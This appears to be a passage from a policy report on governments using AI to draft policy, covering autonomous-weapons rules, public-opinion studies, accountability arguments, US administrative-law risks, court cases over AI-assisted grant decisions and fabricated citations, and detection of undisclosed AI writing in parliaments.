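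On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can hold the department to. An update would also have to deal with definitions. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

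Congress has considered making the standard law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the standard into its draft of the annual defence bill and added a requirement that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Kelly (2026) proposed requirements for human judgement in a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Although the committee's draft would leave "appropriate" just as vague, it would make the existing standard more durable, because a president can rewrite a directive by memorandum but needs Congress to change a statute.

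Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more of these weapons. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (C4ISRNET, 2026) describes the command as a response to slow military purchasing. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps towards setting it up.

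The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. The latest attempt to agree on one ended on 21 November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The countries did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

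Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would still allow some weapons to fire without human approval, so it too is less strict than the "always" in the ITIF poll.

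### When AI drafts a defence paper

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover an AI that drafts a defence white paper. Yet the Pentagon is using AI for more of its paperwork. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a 5 October memo ordering a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. The department has also added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its internal AI platform.

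The Pentagon's closest equivalent to a rule on AI drafting covers computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified input and keeps developers fully accountable for it. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. A ministry could adopt much the same rules for policy papers. However, it could not test in peacetime whether a draft was right to prefer air defences to frigates, in the way that developers can test code.

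Most of the arguments about lethal force don't apply to a defence budget paper. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and limit harm apply to attacks, the dignity argument is about killing, and a draft budget can't start a firefight. The argument from speed doesn't apply either, because defence budgets take months and a minister who insists on reading the draft adds little delay. The case for human approval therefore has to rest on the choices in the paper, such as whether to buy frigates or build hospitals. The polls on lethal force don't measure public opinion on those choices.

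Human approval of each shot does not remove an AI's influence if the AI drafted the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may open fire. Suppose an AI drafts a rule that a ship may shoot at any unidentified boat that comes within two kilometres and ignores two warnings, and an admiral signs it unchanged. An officer then approves every shot, as most poll respondents want, but she applies the AI's distance. If two kilometres is too far for a strait full of fishing boats, the error recurs in every encounter, and the officer may have only seconds to notice it, whereas the admiral had weeks. The concerns about civilian harm and escalation therefore apply to the draft almost as much as to the shot.

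## Why some people accept it and others do not

People often disagree sharply about AI in government, and researchers have tried to work out why. Most of their evidence is correlational. It can show that people who trust the government are keener on its use of AI, but not that trust is the reason. A comfortable life might make people both trusting and keen, or good experiences with a government's AI might have raised their trust. A ministry that wants more acceptance needs to know which explanation is right, and experiments are the best way to find out.

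The studies below cover AI in administration, AI that helps politicians and AI that replaces them, but none specifically covers AI that drafts policy.

### Who supports AI in the UK and Japan

The November 2024 survey of the UK and Japan, which found low support for AI in parliament, also asked respondents about themselves. Pickering and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much support varies with each characteristic among people who are alike in the others the survey measured. The table gives these differences in points on the five-point support scale.

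| Difference between respondents | UK: AI helps MPs | UK: AI decides | Japan: AI helps MPs | Japan: AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point more (of 7) on "AI has many benefits" | +0.23 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| One point more (of 7) on "AI scares me" | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| One point more (of 7) on "I know how AI can help me" | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| One point more (of 7) on trust in government | +0.05 | — | +0.06 | +0.03 |
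| Woman rather than man | (−0.12) | — | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Graduate rather than non-graduate | (+0.13) | −0.16 | — | −0.10 |
| One step to the right (of 10) | +0.04 | +0.04 | — | — |

A dash means no significant difference, and brackets mark estimates that narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

Belief in AI's benefits is among the strongest predictors of support. Someone in the UK who fully agrees that AI has many benefits scores about 1.4 points higher on support for AI that helps MPs than an otherwise similar person who completely disagrees. The gap is about 2.1 points for routine tasks in government offices, which Pickering and colleagues analysed separately.

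It is unsurprising that people with positive attitudes to AI are more likely to support its use in policymaking, since someone who says that AI has many beneficial applications comes close to saying that she supports some of them. The result doesn't show that persuading a sceptic of AI's benefits in medicine would make him want it in parliament. Attitudes to AI also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Adding them to the other characteristics raises the share of variation the regression explains from 10% to 27% for AI that helps British MPs, and from 5% to 13% for AI that makes the decisions.

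Women are mostly more sceptical than men. In the UK, women's support for AI that helps MPs is 0.33 points lower than men's, but only 0.12 points lower after adjusting for attitudes to AI. Much of the British gap is therefore associated with different views of AI in general, though this doesn't explain why those views differ. In Japan, the same adjustment only reduces the gap from 0.22 to 0.18 points.

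British graduates support AI that helps MPs more than non-graduates do, by 0.29 points, or by 0.13 points after adjusting for views of AI. They are 0.16 points less favourable to AI that decides after the same adjustment, but the difference isn't significant without it. Graduates' warmer views of AI seem to offset a greater reluctance to hand over power. Pickering and colleagues suggest that graduates may separate support for innovation from the question of who should hold political authority.

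People who trust the government are mostly more supportive too. In the UK, trust predicts support for AI that helps MPs but not for AI that replaces them. This makes sense, since voters who trust their government have a reason to let it use a new tool but no obvious reason to replace it. The OECD found that individuals who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but the same link does not necessarily hold across countries. Trust in government could therefore recover in a country while its citizens remain wary of government AI.

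Right-leaning Britons are more favourable than left-leaning ones to both uses of AI in parliament, with a difference of about 0.4 points between the two ends of the political scale. The researchers expected the opposite, and speculate that British conservatives associate AI with economic growth. Their article also describes the Japanese left as more supportive than the right, but its regressions show no significant difference in Japan.

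Acceptance may also depend on who is in power. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel reason that in polarised societies people will prefer their own party's politicians to AI, but will be more open to AI when the other side governs. Labour had been in office for only four months when YouGov surveyed the British public, so right-leaning respondents may have been comparing AI with ministers they had voted against. The regressions hold trust in government constant, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect. Repeating the survey under a Conservative government would help to test this explanation.

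### What people want from democracy

Pickering and colleagues modelled their questions on a German study, König's (2022) *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, which compared people's support for AI with their deeper beliefs about how democracy should work. König surveyed 1,115 people from an online panel about six uses of AI, which he grouped into administration, help with political decisions, and the replacement of politicians.

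| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views, and decisions that people can keep contesting | Lower |
| Populist | Politicians who carry out the people's single true will | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best policy | No clear difference |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who govern without bothering the public | Higher |
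| Majoritarian-relativist | Whatever citizens want at the moment, as directly as possible | Higher |

König's explanation is that AI optimises for a goal someone has already set, while liberal democracy is partly a way of arguing about what the goals should be. A person who thinks politics is about delivering results, by whatever means, has less reason to object to AI. The result for technocracy is surprising because governing by AI looks like an extreme form of governing by experts. König suggests that people who want experts in charge have human experts in mind.

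These ideas of democracy hardly predicted support for using AI in administration or to help with political decisions. Optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of support for both uses. König's regressions explain 41% of the variation in support for administrative uses and 35% for help with decisions, but only 16% for replacing politicians.

König also found little sign that political discontent drives support for AI. People who were less satisfied with how democracy works were slightly more favourable to replacing politicians, but his other measures of discontent made no significant difference once he controlled for satisfaction. This is evidence against the idea that support for an AI policymaker, such as the 41% in the Heartland Institute's poll of young Americans, is mainly a protest against politicians. The Heartland result could still be mainly a protest, because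 Heartland began its question by reminding people of their discontent and König did not.

König's results suggest that opinion on AI drafting could depend on what people think a drafter does. One of his questions about help with decisions mentioned AI that informs political decisions in ministries, which is fairly close to drafting. If people see drafting as this kind of help, their general view of AI probably matters most. Their ideas about democracy probably matter more if they think whoever writes the draft has largely made the decision, as many participants in the EU budget experiment seemed to. His data come from one country and predate ChatGPT, so they are out of date as a measure of current support.

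### The reasons a government gives

In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (2024), Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues studied the reasons that might justify using algorithms and AI. They combined a Canadian survey from mid-2019 with one in 15 European countries from March and April 2020, for a total of 16,911 respondents. The study therefore also describes opinion before ChatGPT.

Respondents first read about algorithms that replaced human decision-makers in individual cases, such as choosing whose tax return to audit or which small business gets a loan. Respondents then judged whether each of eight reasons for using such systems was acceptable. They accepted reducing fraud against the government most often (64%) and saving time least often (47%). On average, people accepted 4.44 reasons. Almost a fifth accepted all eight, and another fifth accepted none.

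People accept a reason for using an algorithm more easily than they accept a particular system. Someone can agree that cutting fraud is a good reason to use an algorithm and still object to the one that audits her. The study counted "not sure" as a refusal, which lowers its acceptance figures, but those figures still don't show support for any particular use.

The differences between groups were modest. The oldest respondents accepted about 1.2 more reasons out of eight than the youngest, after adjustment for the other characteristics. People with more education accepted about 0.6 more than people with less, people on low incomes accepted about 0.6 fewer, and women accepted about 0.3 fewer than men. Differences between countries accounted for only around 2% of the variation.

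This age pattern is the reverse of the one in the UK and Japan survey, where older people were generally less supportive. The question asked may explain the difference, since older people might care more about fraud or waste without liking AI any more than younger people do. Opinion may also have changed between 2020 and 2024. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that acceptance will rise as younger generations replace older ones.

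Left-leaning and right-leaning people accepted a similar number of reasons overall, but those on the right were more accepting of efficiency reasons, such as better use of public money, while those on the left were more accepting of fairness reasons, such as stopping officials' biases from influencing decisions. People with populist attitudes were less accepting of the fairness reasons.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that policymakers could adapt their message to each group. But every respondent saw all eight reasons, so the study didn't test whether the efficiency argument makes a conservative more supportive than the fairness argument does. She may only be recognising the argument she already agrees with. A government would also have to make both arguments in public, where each group can hear the one meant for the other.

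### Does familiarity bring acceptance?

Getting used to AI may not lead people to accept policy drafted with it, although officials and technology companies often assume that familiarity with AI brings acceptance. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) traces a version of this assumption to research from the 1980s on how people adopt technology, which found that experience typically increases acceptance. That research was about people choosing tools for themselves, whereas people cannot opt out of a tax rule that a ministry wrote with AI.

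In the OECD's 2025 survey, people who know more about AI are more optimistic about the government's use of it. This seems to support the claim that knowledge makes people optimistic, but the cause could easily run the other way, since people who like AI have more reason to read about it and try it. In König's survey, people who said they knew more about AI were also more optimistic about it, with a correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect). Self-reported knowledge strongly predicted support for government AI only when König left general attitudes to AI out of the analysis. Both explanations fit this result equally well.

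Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found that people who know more about AI are more supportive of regulating it. A better-informed public may therefore accept AI only on stricter terms. This doesn't contradict the OECD, since someone can be hopeful about AI in government and still want strict rules.

Changes over time also give little support to the claim that familiarity with AI increases acceptance. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey on decisions that AI might make, including medical diagnoses, loans and the release of prisoners. Acceptance fell between the waves, although far more people had encountered AI by the second. Bad news about AI, rather than experience of using it, could have caused the fall, but growing familiarity didn't prevent it.

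Denmark also fits the claim poorly. In a 2017 European survey that König cites, 83% of Danes had a positive view of AI, the highest share in the EU, and the country is known for its digital public services. Yet in Sidhu and colleagues' study, 27% of Danes rejected all eight reasons for using algorithms in government, more than in any other country.

The best test is a field experiment with American workers, which political scientist Yotam Margalit discusses in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. In February 2023, the researchers recruited the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. They first asked them whether algorithms should replace humans in government decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole.

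A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff assigned each worker to one of two jobs. One paid $3 and supposedly needed someone good at seeing the bigger picture, while the other paid $1. Both jobs secretly involved the same work, so the workers' experiences differed only in who assigned them the job and whether they got the one they wanted. Several days after that, 1,502 of them completed a final survey, apparently from a different employer, that asked again about AI in government.

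Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for government AI, even among those the algorithm had turned down for the better job. Yet nearly three-quarters of those with an algorithmic boss correctly remembered it, and they were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than those with a human boss.

A single short job builds much less familiarity than years of using a chatbot. Only 15% of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT at the time of the experiment, and the questions were about using AI to carry out policy, not to draft it. Still, the experiment is evidence against König's suggestion that good experiences with AI in commercial settings could build support for it in government, and equally against the fear that one bad encounter with an algorithm will turn people against government AI.

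### Can information change minds?

The same experiment also tested the effect of information. The workers' job was to rate the tone of eight expert comments, which were randomly assigned to be about either AI or fashion. Of the eight AI comments, either seven were favourable and one was critical, or the reverse.

Reading comments about AI changed workers' opinions, whereas having an algorithmic boss had not. Days later, workers who had read mostly favourable comments about AI were more supportive of its use in government than those who had read about fashion. This effect was more than four times as large as the largest estimated effect of having an algorithmic boss. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building rose by 12 percentage points with favourable comments and fell by 8 with critical ones. Favourable comments made sceptics more supportive, and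 critical comments made enthusiasts less supportive.

The comments had little effect on opinions about using AI in punishment, such as parole decisions, where support was already lowest. In a profile of Shir Raviv, who studies public opinion on AI, Columbia University says information from "trusted, nonpartisan sources" can shift views. This experiment can't show that the source matters, because no participants read the same comments from a politician or an AI company.

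A government might hope to persuade people with evidence, such as published results from a pilot project. Two survey experiments in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants, tested whether people interpret such evidence correctly. Participants saw a small table of results for a human and an AI system, and had to say which performed better. The tables covered parking permits, self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners will reoffend.

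People had to compare rates rather than totals to read the tables correctly. For example, if 160 of 200 people are satisfied with a human-run office and 45 of 50 with an AI-run one, the human office has more satisfied customers, but the AI office has the higher satisfaction rate, at 90% against 80%. As a control, some participants saw the same numbers with the neutral labels "Type A" and "Type B".

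Many people's existing views of AI influenced how they interpreted the tables. For parking permits, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose the correct answer when it strongly matched their view of AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly contradicted that view. The pattern was similar for self-driving cars. For reoffending, participants made more mistakes when the results contradicted their view, but they weren't significantly more accurate when the results matched it. The bias didn't vary substantially with education.

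These results are more compatible with the American ones than they seem. The German study tested whether people could interpret a table, not whether the table changed their support. The tables were also hard to read: only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than chance. The American workers read plain sentences and were paid to think about their tone.

Together, the experiments suggest that a government may win support more easily with a one-sided set of expert opinions than with a careful evaluation. That support may not last, because critical opinions also swayed people. Both sets of experiments began before 2024, and opinions may be harder to change now that people have heard many more arguments about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports that 49% of 3,594 participants wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted it to use more.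 The participants were in an experiment mostly about AI decisions, so an ordinary poll might give different figures.

The subject of the information probably matters too. Biały and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government projects or support for them. Existing attitudes, such as concern about privacy, were better predictors. By contrast, Pickering and colleagues cite British trials in which a clear explanation of what a government chatbot was for, and what it could and couldn't do, significantly increased users' trust. But people can try a chatbot for themselves, so the trials don't show that explaining how a ministry used AI to draft a tax rule would work as well.

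## Accountability for a policy that AI drafted

A government may owe people an explanation of how it wrote a tax rule even if the explanation wins it no support. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and bear consequences. One argument against AI drafting is that it weakens this duty:

1. A government owes reasons to the people its policies bind, and the reasons must come from someone those people can question and remove.
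2. An AI model cannot be that someone.
3. Whoever drafts a policy shapes its content, so the reasons the signer gives may not be the ones that produced the text.
4. Therefore, AI drafting weakens accountability.

In the fuel-tax example, a farmer with four hectares wants to know why the exemption starts at five. The minister signed the AI's draft without noticing the threshold, and the AI that chose it holds no public office. If she thinks of a reason now, it won't tell the farmer how the government reached the decision.

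### Do people always deserve reasons?

Philosophers have defended versions of the first premise. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that legitimate public decision-making must leave room for people to take part in it and understand it, and that rule by algorithm threatens this even when it produces better results. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Ludvig Beckman and colleagues focus on publicity, or whether the public can find out the reasons for a decision. On the theory they use, a decision by a public office or court is democratically legitimate only if it serves the aims of the elected lawmakers and rests on accessible reasons that fit those aims. Decisions produced by opaque statistical operations fail this test, though Beckman and colleagues think much depends on how an institution uses the system.

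Neither work is specifically about drafting. An AI-drafted regulation is much less opaque than a computer's risk score, since anyone can read it and argue about it. But readers may still be unable to find out why it sets a particular limit, such as five hectares.

The first premise is also too strong as stated. Parliaments usually don't have to justify a law in court, but voters can remove their members. Judges are often very hard to remove, but they publish their reasons. Most officials in a regulatory agency never face an election, so their accountability depends heavily on the reasons they give. AI drafting therefore threatens accountability more in an agency than in an elected assembly. Alberta's assembly didn't have to prove that two-thirds was the right share of local grain in Alberta Whisky, but a US agency may have to defend a similar number in a safety rule.

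### Could an AI answer for its own draft?

The second premise is the easiest to defend. A chatbot can answer questions about its draft, but it has nothing to lose if its answers are bad. A ministry can switch to another model, but that is more like replacing a faulty thermometer than dismissing an official. The company that built the model can lose a contract, but it sold a general tool and knew nothing about the farmers.

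*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a 2023 bill to regulate AI models, which Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold wrote with help from ChatGPT. One section says that any errors belong to the human authors and not to the language model. The human authors should be responsible, but saying so in the bill doesn't give them an explanation for its contents if they lack one.

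Rabanos and Spaić ask whether text from a machine can be law. Many legal philosophers think of a law as the expression of an authority's intention, and Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT has no intentions. They conclude, however, that law doesn't need an intention behind it, and that courts could interpret such a text. Custom is an older example of law that nobody deliberately wrote. If they are right, the farmer can't escape the tax by proving that an AI chose the five-hectare limit and nobody intended it. That makes it more important that somebody can answer for the rule.

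Valid law may still lack legitimacy. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects that AI that produces law will challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

### When the reasons come after the text

The first half of the third premise is true of the fuel tax, where the drafter's choice of five hectares determined who pays. The second half is less of a problem than it seems, because people can honestly justify a text on grounds that differ from what caused it to be written.

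Suppose the minister does notice the limit before signing and asks her officials about it. They find that the exemption would save a typical farm below five hectares £60 a year, while each claim would cost the tax office £80 to process. This is a decent reason for the limit, and it doesn't matter that it played no part in the AI's drafting, since people often adopt good ideas from lobbyists and rival parties for their own reasons.

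Now suppose she signs first, the smallholders protest, and her officials ask the AI for a justification. It might come up with the same £60 and £80. Those figures may be a good defence of the rule, but they played no part in her decision, because she would have signed the same limit just as readily if a claim had cost £8 to process.

In line with this distinction, American courts judge a regulation on the reasons the agency gave when it issued it, and generally don't accept reasons that its lawyers think of during the lawsuit. But an agency can easily meet this requirement formally by having the same model write both the regulation and its preamble, the official explanation published with it. According to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a staff member recalled that the presenter at the Department of Transportation's demonstration of Gemini described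 most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". If no official has thought through the preamble, the farmer gets reasons when the regulation is issued, but they are no more the government's own than reasons it might invent later.

### Ministers already sign what others wrote

Ministers rarely write their own regulations. Civil servants draft them, and lobbyists and contractors sometimes supply the wording. If signing someone else's text weakens accountability, it was already weak before AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, who concedes much of this. The American public doesn't usually know which staff worked on a rule or whether outside interests supplied its language. Courts reinforce this secrecy with the presumption of regularity,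 the assumption that officials did their jobs properly unless there is good evidence otherwise.

The usual reply is that people can question a human drafter. A minister can phone the civil servant who wrote the clause, and a parliamentary committee can sometimes call her to give evidence. She may remember, for example, that farmers' groups asked for three hectares and the tax office wanted ten. Knowing she may be questioned also gives her a reason to choose carefully.

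This reply works well for civil servants but not for lobbyists. If a haulage company's lobbyist adds a clause to the draft, he has good reason to keep quiet about it, and most people won't know whom to question. A ministry that replaces his text with an AI's draft may even gain some accountability, provided the AI's instructions haven't been written to favour the company.

An AI drafter can also be easier to investigate than a human one in one respect. If the ministry kept its instructions and still has access to the same version of the model, it can repeat the drafting a hundred times under the same conditions, which is impossible with a civil servant. If the limit comes out at five hectares in 95 drafts, something in the instructions or the model's training made five very likely. If it ranges from two to twenty, the number was close to random. Repeating the drafting doesn't show whether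 five is a good limit, though, and the farmer still needs a person to defend it.

The objection therefore weakens the argument without defeating it. AI drafting reduces accountability if it replaces a person who could explain the choices in a draft and nobody else takes on that job. An official could take it on if required to find or supply a reason for every important number before the minister signs. Dooling is more pessimistic. She accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rules, but thinks AI completely undermines the assumption that agencies control the writing. Her view may well be true of an agency that wants rules faster than its experts can read them, but it is too sweeping for one whose experts still question every choice.

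### What American law demands of a rule

The United States has unusually detailed law on how an agency must justify its rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to go through several public steps, and AI could cause trouble at each of them:

| Step | What the agency must do | What could go wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the proposal, usually with the main evidence for it | The proposal cites a study that doesn't exist |
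| Comment | Let the public respond, and consider the responses | Software misfiles a serious objection and no official sees it |
| Final rule | Explain its choices and answer significant comments | The explanation reads well, but no official has thought it through |
| Court review | Defend the rule if someone sues | Opponents don't know that an AI made some of the choices |

Courts must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In theory they defer to the agency, but Ascher notes that they often check in detail whether a rule is "reasonable and reasonably explained". A court can strike down a rule because the agency ignored an important problem or gave reasons that its evidence doesn't support, even if the court wouldn't prefer a different policy.

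The legal effect of an invented citation depends on how much the rule relies on it. Suppose an agency proposes that gas companies inspect their pipeline valves every five years instead of every two, and cites a study, invented by an AI, that supposedly found no increase in leaks. If an opponent notices during the comment period, the agency can remove the citation and look for real evidence. It may have to publish the proposal again, which could easily take more time than the AI saved. If the study is still in the final rule and is the main evidence for the five-year interval, a court may well strike down the rule or send it back to the agency. But if four real studies support the same interval, the court may consider the fake one harmless.

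Leaving public comments unread creates a separate legal risk. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warn that such experiments could lead courts to overturn agencies' actions.

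An agency must by law answer the significant objections in public comments, so counting supporters and opponents is not enough. For example, 12,000 people might write to oppose the new inspection interval, including an engineer who explains that a common type of valve cracks in severe cold. A program that only records sentiment would count her as one more opponent. If the final rule then doesn't address cold weather, the agency has failed to answer a significant objection, even if the count was accurate. But if an official finds the same point in another letter and answers it, missing the engineer's comment probably does no legal harm.

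The Bloomberg report also raises a broader concern, that agencies must show reasoned decision-making but nobody can generally explain how most AI systems reach their conclusions. That alone is unlikely to make a court strike down a rule, because courts mostly judge the written reasons, and nobody can directly observe an official's thinking either. The more serious risk is that those reasons are wrong, or omit something important because software filtered it out.

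### Two court cases involving AI

No court appears to have struck down a federal regulation because an AI drafted it. The two closest rulings so far are about grants, which normally don't go through notice and comment.

The first case began in April 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose which grants to cancel by pasting grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asking, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event affected Black civil rights.

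During the lawsuit, the government argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided context. As Ascher reports, the court found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The ruling is good for accountability because it means a government can't escape blame by pointing at its software. But the lawyers also questioned a former DOGE employee, and he couldn't explain the standard behind the decisions. He testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it understood the term, according to the Miami Herald.

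In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that the grant cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The grant holders had also called the cancellations arbitrary, but McMahon did not rule against the government on that ground, so the ruling gives little indication of how courts will apply the arbitrariness test to AI-written rules.

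The finding about authority may matter more for drafting. The acting head of the NEH had formally cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon nevertheless concluded that DOGE officials had exercised the decisive authority, so the right official's approval didn't settle who had decided. Opponents of an AI-drafted rule might argue that an agency head who signs whatever the model produces has likewise given away a decision Congress entrusted to her. But they would have to persuade a court to extend the ruling, because DOGE officials, not ChatGPT, took over the decision at the NEH.

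The second case is closer to the invented study about valves. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the conditions of its teenage pregnancy prevention grants to favour abstinence and what it called "body literacy". Two county governments and several health and education groups sued. On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) stopped HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling.

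The department's documents cited seven articles. According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, found that two appeared to be entirely invented, and nobody could find three others in the journals named. He called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations. That is a plausible inference from the errors, not a finding about who wrote the documents or with what tool.

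Besides the fake citations, Cooper wrote that HHS had offered no explanation or evidence for insisting on abstinence across the board, according to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*. He accepted that the department could form its own views on teenage pregnancy, but not that it could impose "unreasonable or unexplained" conditions, the South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports. He might therefore have ruled against HHS even if all seven articles had been real. The order is temporary, and Common Dreams reports that Cooper did not reinstate about $67 million in grants that HHS had already terminated.

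A separate dispute could make winning such cases less useful. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel an agency's rule for everyone. If they can't, a successful challenge to an AI-drafted rule based on an invented study might protect only the people who sued, and the rule could still bind everyone else.

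### Telling the public about AI use

Opponents can hardly challenge an agency's use of AI if they don't know about it. Dooling points out that US agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and AI-written text can easily pass as human. Agencies have to publish annual lists of their AI uses. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counts 82 entries in the Environmental Protection Agency's list for 2025, not all of them public. But these lists describe systems, so a company that has to obey a new pesticide rule can't tell from them whether AI wrote a particular paragraph of it.

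Politicians also have a reason to hide their use of AI. In November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire law that the city council had adopted. According to Rabanos and Spaić, his prompt was 49 words long. He had hidden ChatGPT's role from the 35-member council because he thought it would otherwise never have put the proposal to a vote. He may have been right, but his colleagues then approved the law without knowing a fact that he thought would have changed their minds.

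In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (June 2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues estimated how common undisclosed AI writing is. They studied written statements in the UK Parliament, which ministers use to announce policy and other news, and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained a program on texts from before 2022 and on AI-written versions of them, then ran it on texts up to April 2026. The program gives each word and pair of words a positive weight if AI uses it more and a negative weight if people do, then adds up the weights.

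| | UK, 2021 | UK, 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text classified as AI-written | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph classified as AI-written | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The earliest column for each country shows the program's mistakes, since hardly anyone in parliament could have used a language model then. The researchers also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", checked the matches by hand, and found none in which the author disclosed using a language model.

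The British paragraph figure needs some correction. Let p be the true share of statements with an AI-written paragraph, and suppose that the program catches all of them and still flags 2.35% of the rest by mistake. Then:

0.1545 = p + 0.0235 × (1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.13, or 13% of statements. On the same assumptions, about one in eight flagged statements would be entirely human. But the program had already flagged 3.5% of statements in 2022, nearly all of them from before ChatGPT's release, so its error rate may change as topics and writing styles do. If its error rate were 3.5%, about one in five flagged statements would be entirely human. The study is good evidence that AI use is rising, especially in Sweden, where whole texts produced almost no false alarms at the start, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular minister used AI.

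Suvanto and colleagues call the failure to disclose AI use an "egregious violation" of official guidelines, which is harsh given that, as they say, none of these guidelines is binding. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, for instance, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Even a universal label would do little for the farmer, because "Drafted with AI" could describe a regulation in which an AI corrected the punctuation or one in which it chose who pays the tax. He would be helped more by a record that the model proposed five hectares, that officials compared this with three and ten, and that a named official recommended keeping it for stated reasons, none of which a detector can recover from the final text.

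### An experiment on trust and control

Disclosure may also change how people see the government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested how people in the UK respond to descriptions of AI in casework. They treat AI as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) but can't fully observe or control how the agent does it. A homeowner has this problem with a builder if she can't tell good wiring from bad. Wuttke and colleagues identify three ways in which AI can make it worse for officials and citizens:

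- **Assessability** is whether people can understand and check how the AI decides. It is low if a tax office can't find out why its software audits some people and not others.
- **Dependency** is the loss of the ability to do without the AI. It grows if the office dismisses its auditors and can no longer check returns when the software fails.
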